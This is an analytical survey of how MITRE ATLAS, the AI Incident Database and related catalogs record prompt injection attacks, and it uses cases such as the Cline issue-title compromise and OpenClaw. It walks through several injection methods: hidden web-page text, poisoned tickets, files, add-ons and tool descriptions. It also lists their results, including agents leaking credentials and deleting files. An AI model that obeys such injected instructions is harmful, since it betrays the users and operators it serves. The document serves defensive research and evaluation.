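# Public catalogs of prompt injection incidents and disclosures: what they include, repeat and miss

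## What prompt injection is and what a catalog record can show

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, and the model follows them instead of those from the company running the software or the person using it. Researchers have shown the attack on search chatbots and coding tools, and outsiders have used it against systems in public use.

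No single public register covers prompt injection attacks, so anyone who wants a list of real cases has to assemble it from catalogs with other purposes: MITRE ATLAS, which collects attack techniques against AI; the AI Incident Database, which collects harms; AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database; the lists of OWASP, a software security nonprofit; CVE records, which number publicly known software flaws; and the blogs and trackers of individual researchers. What such a list can prove depends on how the attack works and on when someone records it between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

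### An assistant reads a web page

Suppose a user asks the assistant in her browser to summarise a hotel's web page. The application combines its operator's standing instructions, her request and the contents of the page, and sends them to the model as one input. An attacker has added a paragraph to the page in white letters on a white background, so she cannot see it but the model still receives it. The paragraph contains an instruction to end the summary with a warning that her booking account has expired and a link to renew it. If the model follows the instruction, she gets an otherwise accurate summary ending in a phishing link that appears to come from the assistant itself.

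David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompt injection is possible because a model has no separate channels for data and instructions and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix.

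The hotel page is an indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrive in content that the system reads. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types them in. The name comes from a direct case in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, set to translate a sentence into French, would drop the task if the sentence ordered a different output. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed calling this prompt injection. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered any mention of remote work, and users promptly got it to post a threat to overthrow the president. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar acted on page text that the user could not see.

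Direct and indirect prompt injection usually have different victims. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, note that a third party carries out the indirect attack and often harms the system's own user. Their glossary separately defines a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusals. Any count of prompt injection depends on whether it includes jailbreaks.

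It will change again with the threshold for calling something a flaw. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* reports that indirect injection is among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft. The company counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data leaving the system or an action the user did not intend. Hidden text that only made the hotel sound nicer would probably not qualify. A flaw can also be "fixed" while the model remains open to injection. According to the same page, after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak a user's data through an image's web address, Microsoft blocked that kind of leak and looked for similar routes. It did not claim to have made the model immune to injected text, and it regards the risk as inherent in current models.

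### One flaw from discovery to attack

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the vendor privately, the vendor releases a fix, and then one of them publishes the flaw. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports that about 88% of the disclosures in its sample of ordinary software came from vendors that had already released the fix. When the vendor's fix came first, the announcement came an average of about 17 days later. Attackers may exploit the flaw at any point, including before the vendor knows about it.

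The case of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, departed from that order and left an unusual number of dated records. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that the public files on GitHub. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude and could execute commands, and its prompt included the title of every new issue. Late that month Adnan Khan, a security researcher who blogs as adnanthekhan, noticed that anyone with a GitHub account could therefore run code on Cline's build system by opening an issue with a crafted title. An attacker could then plant files that a nightly release job would reuse, and so steal the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and it worked every time.

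According to the timeline in *Clinejection* (2026), Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried three more times, received only a ticket number, and published on 9 February. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) confirms that the report went unaddressed and that Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of publication. While then replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate AI agent, without the user's consent. Cline withdrew that version about eight hours later.

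An attacker may have been active earlier. Khan noticed odd failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, of the kind his own published tool for such attacks causes. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a later reconstruction, uses an archive of GitHub activity to date a series of test issues from a single account to 31 January. Khan's report was still unanswered when the failures and test issues occurred.

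Several of the events in this story, but not all, could produce public records. Only Khan and Cline could see the private report. Anyone could read the test issues and build logs, but few people had a reason to look. Catalogs of flaws and techniques could cite Khan's post, the fix left a visible change in Cline's code, and the tampered release led to an advisory, press coverage and an incident record. If Cline had answered in January and both sides had then kept quiet, the code change might be the only trace an outsider could find. If a product runs only on its maker's servers, outsiders might not be able to see even the code change.

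Khan's timeline is also more detailed than structured records normally are. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) gathered the machine-readable evidence on 3,758 software flaws with signs of exploitation. Disclosure could be dated for 98% of them, but the report to the vendor and the vendor's acknowledgement could not be dated for any. Most of the exploitation dates (2,401 of 3,756) were the day a catalog listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack.

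### Four grades of evidence

A laboratory test and a theft can sit in the same catalog under the same heading. Four grades keep them apart.

| Grade | What the evidence has to show | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The attack worked on a real or realistic system, and the person behind it was not attacking a victim. | A researcher hides text on her own web page, asks a commercial assistant to summarise it, and receives a dummy password from her own test account. |
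| Attempted | A real attacker deployed it, and there is no evidence that it worked. | A search company finds 300 shop pages with hidden orders to recommend one brand of vitamins. Nobody can point to an assistant that did so. |
| Exploited | A real attacker used it successfully against a system or person that had not agreed to it. | A mail provider's logs show that a stranger's message made a customer's assistant forward her inbox to an outside address. What the stranger did with the mail is unknown. |
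| Exploited with documented harm | The attack succeeded, and a document attests to a loss that followed from it. | A hidden line in an invoice leads a firm's assistant to swap the account number. The firm pays €40,000 to a thief, and a police report records the loss. |

Each grade applies to an event and the evidence for it, so one flaw can have several grades. Khan's test on the copied repository was a demonstration, but only of the first step. The issues of 31 January look like at least an attempt. Khan believed that somebody had tampered with the stored build files, but he could not tell whether it was an attacker or another researcher. On 10 February, a catalog entry could correctly have listed the flaw as demonstrated, with a possible attempt, but that entry would have been out of date a week later.

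The release of 17 February counts as exploited, with a reservation about the cause. An outsider certainly used a stolen token, but we can only infer that the token leaked through an injected issue title. The inference is a good one. Khan called the issue agent the most obvious way in, while admitting that it was unclear, and Rizwan describes the same route without identifying the specific issue used.

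The harm is harder to grade. Rizwan rates the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and nobody took user data. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats the grith.ai blog's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads, but its title presents them as 4,000 compromised machines. Unwanted software is a mild harm, but a cautious cataloger would still classify the case as exploited rather than as having caused harm.

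Mixing up the grades can badly distort a dataset. In the first run of their measurement, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had 5,620 flaws with an exploitation date, but 2,225 of those dates (40%) came from Exploit-DB, a public library of exploit code. A collection program had recorded each publication of code as an attack. After they corrected this, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. They found the error only because each date was still linked to its source record. They studied ordinary software, but this mistake is at least as easy to make with prompt injection, where the exploit may be a few sentences in a blog post.

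### What one record stands for

Catalogs also differ in what they count. Suppose a flaw in a mail assistant receives one CVE number, attackers use it on three companies, and the press publishes twenty reports. The flaw would have one entry in a catalog of CVEs, three in a catalog of events, and twenty in a catalog of press reports. It would add one entry to a list of attack techniques, or none if the technique is already there. All of these totals are correct, but no fixed ratio converts one into another, because the next flaw may have no victims and just as much press.

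The Cline release, for example, is one incident in the AI Incident Database but two package records in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source packages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* names prompt injection in its description, and the database's page on *Cline CLI* shows five reports under that incident number. OSV's advisory on the release, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), gives the cause as a compromised publishing token, rates the severity low and assigns no category of weakness. A keyword search for "prompt injection" would miss the advisory because the phrase does not appear in it. OSV's other record, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), lists the advisory among its origins under the label "ghsa-malware", although the advisory describes the added package as non-malicious.

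A catalog can also combine many attacks into one record. The AI Incident Database puts the whole wave of attacks on the remote-work Twitter bot, by many different users, into Incident 352. That incident has four reports, including *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the post in which Willison coined the term.

The security company Mindgard divided its records more finely when it published two other Cline flaws separately on 18 November 2025. *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (2025) and *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) list the same discovery and reporting dates, and in both the attacker plants instructions in a source code file. The first attack runs the attacker's code on the user's machine, and the second steals secret keys. Two records make sense for an engineer who has to block both attacks, but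 someone counting the ways hostile text can reach the model would count only one.

Raw totals from two catalogs are therefore not comparable until the reader knows five things about each. The first is what the catalog includes. A collection of harms has no obvious place for Khan's test on a copied repository, while a collection of techniques may include only entries of that kind. The second is who decides what to include, and on what evidence. An editor who reads the sources can catch a mislabelled demonstration that an automatic import would let through. The third is whether one record stands for a technique, a flaw, an event or a document. The fourth is how many records concern prompt injection, including those, like the Cline advisory, that never use the term. The fifth is whether the catalog marks exploitation, and whether it does so in a field that readers can filter or only in the prose.

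## MITRE ATLAS case studies

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalog of how intruders behave on ordinary computer networks. Both catalogs distinguish tactics, an attacker's goals (such as getting in or stealing data), from techniques, the ways of reaching them. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, counts 16 tactics and about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release. Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051, with separate entries under it for direct injection (AML.T0051.000) and indirect injection (AML.T0051.001).

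Someone looking for real exploits would turn to the case studies rather than the techniques. MITRE publishes the case studies to illustrate the techniques, so a case study can be a researcher's test that had no victim.

### How MITRE builds a case

In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks showed that an outsider could put instructions in a support ticket to a firm using Atlassian's Jira Service Management, and the firm's own AI agent would obey them. ATLAS splits the attack into six steps and gives each a tactic and a sentence or two of explanation. In the fifth step, under Collection, the injected text makes the agent gather details of other tickets. In the sixth, under Exfiltration, the agent posts them in a reply that the outsider can read. The steps also link the case to techniques, so a single case usually appears under several techniques. The record is easiest to read on PromptRiskDB,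 an independent site that republishes ATLAS data.

In the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, the rest of a case record consists of a name, a prose summary, references, a target, an actor, a date and a type. The type is either Exercise, for a researcher's demonstration, or Incident, for an attack by a real adversary. The actor is the researcher in an exercise and the attacker in an incident, though MITRE often has to list the attacker as unknown. Incident records also list who reported the incident.

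Each date in the file has a marker for its precision, because a case dated 1 February 2024 may have happened at any time that month. PromptRiskDB's pages print the date without the marker. The file has no field for whether the attack worked or how the vendor responded. That information appears only in the prose summary, if at all.

### Who can submit a case, and what MITRE accepts

Anyone can propose a case. MITRE (2026) invites submissions at the end of its report on the AI agent OpenClaw, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new submission process meant to make contributing easier. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) credits the new case in the September 2025 release to a user's submission, and the security company Trend Micro announced that its research had become AML.CS0028.

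The acceptance rule is less clear, since none of these announcements gives a test that a submission has to pass. The closest thing to one is the general description of ATLAS, repeated in Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*, as a knowledge base built on observed attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams (people who attack a system to test it) and security groups. The description doesn't specify how realistic a demonstration must be. Trend Micro called its acceptance rare because MITRE had taken only 31 cases since 2020, but that figure is weak evidence of selectivity unless we also know how many MITRE turned down.

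The accepted cases suggest that the rule for inclusion is fairly loose in practice. Nearly all of the recent ones cite a public source, though one, on deepfakes used against identity checks, has an empty reference list. The target can be a replica. The security company Zenity attacked a customer service agent that it had built itself, modelled on one belonging to McKinsey. The attack also need not have been carried out in full. In another exercise, Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private registries of software images, about 70% of which allowed outsiders to write to them, but MITRE's summary describes tampering with the AI models inside only as something an attacker could do.

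Some contributors to ATLAS also have their own work in its case studies. Zenity helped MITRE write the AI agent techniques published in September 2025, and at least two cases are based on its demonstrations. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to the latest expansion, including Microsoft and Fujitsu, and researchers from both companies are behind cases that MITRE added in mid-2026. This isn't improper, since the people who find attacks are the natural ones to write them up, but it means that a company with a research team and a reason to publish is much more likely to appear in ATLAS than a company that suffered an attack and didn't disclose it.

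### From 13 cases to at least 65

Some guides to ATLAS count 42 case studies and others count 57, and each figure was correct for a particular release. MITRE numbers its cases from AML.CS0000, so the 15th case is number 0014, as MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) confirms. Every case also has an entry date, so the July 2026 file shows how the total grew.

| Date | Release | Cases | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
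| June 2021 | 2.0.0 | 13 | MITRE's release notes |
| October 2021 | 2.2.0 | 15 | MITRE's release notes |
| September 2025 | 5.0.0 | 33 | MITRE's release notes |
| November 2025 | 5.1.0 | 42 | Case numbers and entry dates |
| 6 February 2026 | | 52 | Case numbers and entry dates |
| 31 March 2026 | | 57 | Case numbers and entry dates |
| 30 June 2026 | | 63 | Case numbers and entry dates |
| July 2026 | 2026.07 | at least 65 | Case numbers |

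The opening figure comes from MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), the notes for the site's launch. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* dates version 5.1.0 to November 2025, when the numbering reached 42, and CyberDefenders counts 57 in the May 2026 release. The derived totals are correct only if MITRE has never skipped or withdrawn a number. That seems likely, because they match the stated totals wherever both are available.

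ATLAS therefore took more than four years to go from 13 cases to 33 and then added at least 32 in ten months. This growth is poor evidence that attacks on AI became more common, though they may well have, because it mostly reflects how much work MITRE's editors did. Much of it is backlog. The blog Embrace the Red showed in November 2023 that a shared document could make Google's Bard leak a user's conversation, and MITRE added the case 17 months later, in April 2025. MITRE took 15 months to add an October 2024 demonstration against Anthropic's Claude. By contrast, an attack on OpenClaw that researchers published on 3 February 2026 was in ATLAS three days later. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases, according to Cunningham and Dotter.

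### Case type and technique maturity

Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded its techniques by the evidence that they work, a grade it calls technique maturity. MITRE calls a technique feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and realized if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Cunningham and Dotter report that the ATLAS site now lets visitors filter techniques by maturity.

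It is easy to confuse a technique's label with a case's type. PromptRiskDB labels direct prompt injection as realized, but the first case listed under it is an exercise, in which the security company HiddenLayer attacked OpenClaw. Both labels can be right, because a technique needs only one real attacker to become realized, and the laboratory tests stay filed under it. But anyone who filtered for realized techniques and downloaded their cases as a set of real attacks would wrongly include HiddenLayer's test. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had to correct much the same mistake with published exploit code.

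A technique and its subdivisions can have different maturity labels. In the July 2026 file, searching open technical databases is labeled "demonstrated", but one of its subdivisions, searching journals and conference proceedings, is labeled only "feasible".

The case type is a better guide to real attacks, but it is still coarser than the four grades of evidence. Of the 39 cases numbered 0025 to 0063, 28 are exercises and 11 are incidents. An incident may be an attempt, a partial success or a tool for sale. One is ProKYC, a deepfake tool on sale to criminals for defeating identity checks, and MITRE describes how a buyer could use it. Another involves phishing pages with altered logos, which fooled one part of a detection system before other parts caught them.

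An exercise may involve people who never agreed to it. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned add-on for OpenClaw, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. It contained a prompt injection that made their agents contact his server. He used the access only to warn them, and MITRE reasonably classes the case as an exercise, though most demonstrations don't reach strangers' machines. The type MITRE assigns evidently depends on the attacker's intentions.

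More than two thirds of the recent case studies are researchers' tests. CyberDefenders' guide describes the case studies as "real attacks on real systems", and Vectra AI's guide calls them real-world attacks. These descriptions fit the tests only if a researcher's test counts as a real attack.

### Thirteen cases of indirect injection

In a copy of the data from May 2026, PromptRiskDB's *Indirect* lists 13 cases under AML.T0051.001.

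| Event | Shown by | System | Where the instructions were | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Researchers, unnamed | Bing Chat | Open web page | Assistant coaxes personal details out of the user |
| May 2023 | Embrace the Red | ChatGPT | Public website | Conversation leaks through an image address |
| November 2023 | Embrace the Red | Google Bard | Shared document | Conversation leaks through an image address |
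| February 2024 | Embrace the Red | Google Gemini | Untrusted content | Tool runs one turn later, avoiding a safeguard |
| February 2024 | Embrace the Red | ChatGPT | Shared document | False facts enter the assistant's memory |
| August 2024 | Zenity | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | User receives the attacker's bank details |
| August 2024 | PromptArmor | Slack AI | Post in a public channel | Secret key leaks |
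| October 2024 | HiddenLayer | Claude Computer Use | PDF file | Agent deletes the user's files |
| May 2025 | Embrace the Red | Claude Computer Use | Website | Agent downloads and runs a program |
| June 2025 | Cato Networks | Jira Service Management | Support ticket | Other tickets leak |
| June 2025 | Backslash Security | Cursor | Web page read by a tool | Credentials leak, if the user approves the command |
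| January 2026 | Jamieson O'Reilly | OpenClaw | Open control interface | Credentials and control of the agent |
| February 2026 | HiddenLayer | OpenClaw | Web page | Lasting remote control of the agent |

All 13 cases are exercises, and PromptRiskDB lists the technique as demonstrated. MITRE has added 11 of the cases since March 2025, and its July 2026 release still lists them as exercises. Five of the 13 come from Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red. Without his work, the tally would be more than a third smaller, but the technique would be just as dangerous. Two of his cases use the same image trick on different products, and ATLAS counts both.

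The list is a respectable set of worked examples, but it doesn't contain every indirect injection in ATLAS. Four demonstrations were already in the data by the end of March 2026 and are missing from it:

- Zenity's attack by email on its imitation customer service agent, which PromptRiskDB shows under the parent technique, AML.T0051.
- A demonstration by Pillar Security, which hid instructions in the configuration files of AI coding assistants, using characters that people cannot see.
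- O'Reilly's poisoned add-on.
- A demonstration by Invariant Labs, which put instructions in the description of a tool, where an agent reads them before using it.

In June and July 2026 MITRE added two more. In one, EchoLeak, Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email extract company data without the recipient opening it. According to MITRE, Microsoft fixed the flaw and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. In the other, SafeBreach used instructions in the titles of calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini delete events, operate household devices and start a video call. ATLAS contains at least 18 demonstrations of indirect injection, counting these six but not O'Reilly's open control interface.

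Other cases involve direct injection or a mixture of direct and indirect injection. Researchers at Cybernews typed a request that made Lenovo's support chatbot store malicious code in the chat history. The code ran when a human support agent opened the transcript. Microsoft researchers used a prompt to execute code in Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents. A single record, LLMSmith, covers 20 flaws in 11 frameworks.

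The case lists for each technique overlap, so adding them up would not give a reliable total. HiddenLayer's web page attack on OpenClaw appears under both direct and indirect injection. The Jira case also appears under AML.T0093, a related technique that PromptRiskDB describes as planting prompts where a public-facing application will take them in. Reading each case summary is safer, and for the 39 cases numbered 0025 to 0063 it gives 19 exercises in which prompt injection is a central part of the attack.

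ATLAS also includes two incidents, which count as attempted because both failed. In June 2025 Check Point Research reported malware containing text apparently meant to make AI-based malware detectors classify it as harmless. The text did not work on the models Check Point tried, and the malware looked unfinished. In July 2025 someone slipped code into Amazon's Q extension for programmers that would start an AI agent and instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code in an official release, but says a syntax error kept it from running. The second case is a borderline injection, since the attacker tampered with the product and did not need to get a model to treat data as instructions.

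The malware case also shows that a technique's label can depend on where MITRE files a case. Text hidden in a file for an AI system to read is indirect injection by the usual definition, and a real attacker seems to have written it. But MITRE does not include the case among the 13 it files under indirect injection. If it did, indirect injection would have a fair claim to the "realized" label, which requires that a real attacker used the technique, whether or not the attack succeeded.

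None of the other nine incidents is a prompt injection in the narrow sense. They include stolen cloud credentials, malicious model files and a fake email connector that secretly copied its users' mail to the attacker. One is a jailbreak, which some people count as prompt injection. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 built tools to get around the restrictions on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and its customers made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. That attack succeeded, so the number of successful prompt injection incidents among these 39 cases is one if jailbreaks count and zero otherwise.

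### The exposed ClawdBot case

One of the 13, the ClawdBot case, probably should not be there. ClawdBot was an early name of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their messaging accounts. In January 2026 O'Reilly searched the internet for its control interfaces and found hundreds, some with no login. Through them he could read credentials for other services. He also typed requests into the chat window, and in at least one instance got the agent to run commands with full control of its container, a sealed-off environment.

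ATLAS, too, reserves the term indirect injection for prompts that arrive through a separate channel. MITRE's summary of this case mentions no such channel and says that O'Reilly prompted the agent directly. His messages could count as direct injection, or as no injection at all, since the agent was designed to take orders from the chat window its owner used and the failure was that a stranger could reach it. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* breaks the case into ten steps with ten techniques. With that many techniques to match to steps, one loose mapping is unsurprising. Whoever made it may have been thinking of the messaging channels that an intruder could have used next.

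One wrong link in 13 is an error rate of about 8%. This hardly matters to a defender using ATLAS as a checklist, but it would matter to someone using the 13 as labelled data, for instance to test a program that detects indirect injection. The word "exercise" also fits the case poorly, because the exposed assistants belonged to other people and MITRE's summary mentions no permission from them.

### What the OpenClaw investigation added

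That case and three others entered the data file on 6 February 2026, and MITRE published them in a short report on 9 February. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, announced the work as an analysis of OpenClaw incidents, and the report also uses the word "incidents", but the data file lists all four as exercises.

Only two of them are clear cases of prompt injection. One is O'Reilly's poisoned add-on. MITRE reports that it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, apparently because he had exploited a weakness in the registry to make it look popular. Sixteen people are known to have run it. In the other, HiddenLayer's web page got the agent to run a script by imitating the special markers that OpenClaw uses to structure its prompts. The script then wrote lasting instructions into the agent's future prompts, through which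 the attacker could keep sending commands. The fourth case is a serious flaw found by the company DepthFirst, but MITRE's summary of it involves no injected prompt. The flaw let a malicious link steal the agent's access token through the user's browser, turn off the agent's confirmation requests and run commands on the machine.

The investigation also produced seven new techniques, suggested defences, and a graph of the routes the four attacks took. MITRE named direct and indirect injection among the most common techniques in the graph, along with misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. This is useful to someone securing an OpenClaw installation. Cunningham and Dotter call it the first ATLAS rapid response report, and the faster process behind it is a real improvement on a 17-month wait.

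The report's broader claims are weaker. MITRE says that the graph helps to identify the techniques adversaries rely on, and that maturity can serve as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". But the graph summarises what three groups of researchers chose to try in ten days. They were looking for striking weaknesses in a newly popular program, and a thief might have stopped at the open control interfaces. Maturity is also a poor proxy for likelihood. The report's table marks data theft through an agent's tools as realized, which means that at least one attacker has done it. The table doesn't show how often this happens, and none of the four OpenClaw cases was an attack by a thief.

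### Illustrations used as a sample

MITRE picks cases that show how a technique works, and one good example is more useful for this than twenty similar ones. If the same attack worked on a mail assistant every week for a year, the incidents after the first would add little to the catalog. MITRE's summaries of the OpenClaw attacks focus on what makes each one unique. Trend Micro promoted its case as the first in ATLAS to follow an attack through cloud and container systems.

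The 13 indirect injection cases look as if they were chosen this way. They cover eight product families, with no more than two cases in each. Real attacks are unlikely to be spread so evenly, although with only 13 cases, part of the pattern may be luck. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, and none of the 19 injection exercises is one, so the exercises cannot be used to estimate how often injection works.

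The absence of successful attacks is also hard to interpret. Attackers may rarely have succeeded with prompt injection before mid-2026, but victims may just as well have failed to notice attacks or reported them only to the vendor or to MITRE's separate incident-sharing database. Because the catalog gets most of its injection cases from researchers' publications, it would look much the same either way, so evidence about attacks in the wild has to come from elsewhere.

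ATLAS is still a useful starting point. Its cases have stable numbers, nearly all of them can be traced to a public source, and their division into steps lets readers compare attacks that look different on the surface. A program can filter on the type field, which separates most tests from most attacks. MITRE also revises old cases. The file shows changes in July 2026 to the record of O'Reilly's add-on, which was then almost six months old. For researchers studying the forms indirect injection can take, ATLAS has at least 18 good examples.

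The ATLAS case studies have large gaps in their coverage of what has happened to real users. The cases up to number 0064 don't include the tampered Cline release, even though it installed OpenClaw, the agent MITRE had investigated that same month.

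## The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database has a record of the tampered Cline release, although ATLAS has no case study of it. The database collects events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The release qualifies because it put unwanted software on people's machines, but most of the demonstrations in ATLAS don't meet that criterion. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, now runs the database, which opened to the public in November 2020. It covers every kind of AI harm, from robotaxi collisions to faked celebrity endorsements, and very few of its records involve prompt injection.

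Anyone can submit a news story or other document, and the editors decide what to do with it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), whose second version is dated 1 October 2026, sets out their current rules. An editor may depart from a rule if following it would make a record less accurate, less clear or less fair to the evidence, and should leave a short note when the departure matters.

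### Reports, incidents and issues

In this database, a report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's disclosure. The editors store it with its own number, author, date and text. An incident is the editors' own account of one event, with a title, a description of about 500 characters, a date, and the names of those who built the system, those who used it and those it harmed. An issue is a hazard or vulnerability that nobody has yet tied to an event of harm or near harm. In practice, it is a report marked as an issue, with no incident number.

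Report 6852 seems to be an example. It contains a Korea JoongAng Daily story, *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), about researchers who used prompt injection to get dangerous advice out of medical chatbots. The report has no incident attached, as one would expect if no patient received the advice.

The database at first had no category for "issues", which are items that describe a risk but no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed the category after two years of submissions had left the editors with a backlog of such items. The idea came from CVE, the numbering system for software flaws. The paper explains that computer security treats a known weakness in web server software separately from the exposure of one server's private data, and that other people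 who run the software should not have to wait for an exposure before they act. One example from the backlog was a set of nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, which the editors were holding back until somebody documented a misidentified Palestinian. In a blog post about the paper, McGregor and colleagues gave an example closer to prompt injection. Researchers had shown that small changes to a street sign could fool an image classifier, and the editors ruled that this was not an incident because nobody had exploited the flaw.

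Their definition of an issue covers harm that has yet to "occur or be detected", so if thieves are using a prompt injection flaw in a mail assistant and no victim has noticed, the flaw is still filed as an issue, alongside flaws that nobody has used.

Two rules limit duplication. Under the many-to-one rule, a new source about a known event goes into the existing incident as another report, even if the source is a lawsuit or a regulator's decision that came much later. The second rule lets editors group variants under the first incident. Variants are separate events that involve the same system and have substantially similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues introduced them because a text generator can produce thousands of similar failures, far too many for editors to write up individually.

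The variant rule could greatly reduce the count of prompt injections. If one trick worked on the same mail assistant at fifty companies, the database might list one incident with 49 variants. It might also list several incidents, because Atherton and McGregor let editors separate repeated events when grouping them would hide distinct victims or places. They also let a campaign have its own incident alongside incidents for particular attacks within it, with the same report attached to both. Adding up incidents can therefore count some harms twice and count several others as one.

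### The five-question test

For a submission to become an incident, the editor has to answer yes to five questions:

- Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
- Can the source establish that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Did the AI help to cause the harm? The working test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
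- Did somebody or something suffer harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Prompt injection research usually passes the first three questions and fails the fourth. Near harm makes the fourth question harder to apply. Atherton and McGregor define it as a chain of events that could readily have led to harm but was stopped by something independent of the system. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. If a scammer uses a cloned voice and a bank clerk stops the customer from paying, that is also near harm.

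Atherton and McGregor then list kinds of material that editors should presume to be outside the incident collection. These include proof-of-concept security demonstrations "without exploitation-related harm or credible external near harm" and aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events. A survey that found hidden instructions on hundreds of web pages would probably count as an aggregate claim, even if the attackers were real, unless it traced a particular campaign or victim. The survey could still enter as an issue.

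Three cases show where the test puts different injections.

If a researcher uses hidden instructions to make a commercial assistant leak a dummy password from her own test account, the record is an issue at most, because nobody lost anything or was about to. The same goes for EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as long as there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. Most of the ATLAS exercises on indirect injection would also be issues at most.

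Under the incident database's rules, a well-meaning researcher's test can still count as an incident if it harmed outsiders or came close to harming them. Incident 1604 concerns OpenAI models that reportedly compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Jamieson O'Reilly's search for exposed ClawdBot interfaces might also qualify, since he could read strangers' credentials. ATLAS calls his search an exercise because he wasn't an adversary.

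As an example of a security incident, Atherton and McGregor describe somebody manipulating a support chatbot into transferring control of an account. This clearly qualifies as an incident because it involves an event, a system, a victim and a loss of control, and the takeover would not have happened that way without the chatbot's authority over accounts.

Some of these cases may not be prompt injections. If the attacker's message made the bot skip a customer verification step that the operator required, it overrode the operator's instructions. But if the operator let the bot change an account's email address for anyone who asked politely, the bot followed its instructions and the permissions were at fault. Atherton and McGregor put exploited vulnerabilities and unsafe permissions in the same category. That is sensible for a collection of harms, but anyone building an injection dataset has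 to read the sources to work out which happened.

An attack usually isn't near harm if a safeguard built into the product blocks it as designed, even when the attacker and target are real. For example, a stranger might email a company with hidden instructions to forward an employee's inbox, and the assistant's filter might remove them before the model sees them. If the filter had missed the instructions and an unrelated network fault had stopped the forwarding, the event probably would be near harm. The guide allows for attempted exploits that an outside intervention, a failed step or an independent circumstance prevented, provided that a real target was in credible danger. The code in Amazon's Q extension that told an AI agent to delete users' files, but failed because of a syntax error, looks like a good candidate.

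Confirmation prompts are harder to classify. If an assistant asks the user to approve a suspicious transfer and she refuses, the request was a built-in safeguard, but the refusal was a decision by a person outside the system. An editor could reasonably classify the case either way.

The rule therefore includes some attempted attacks and excludes others, depending on what stopped them. It also excludes most cases in which defences worked, so nobody could use the database to estimate how often injection succeeds. A product that blocked 10,000 attacks and let one through might have a single record.

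### The AIXBT wallet

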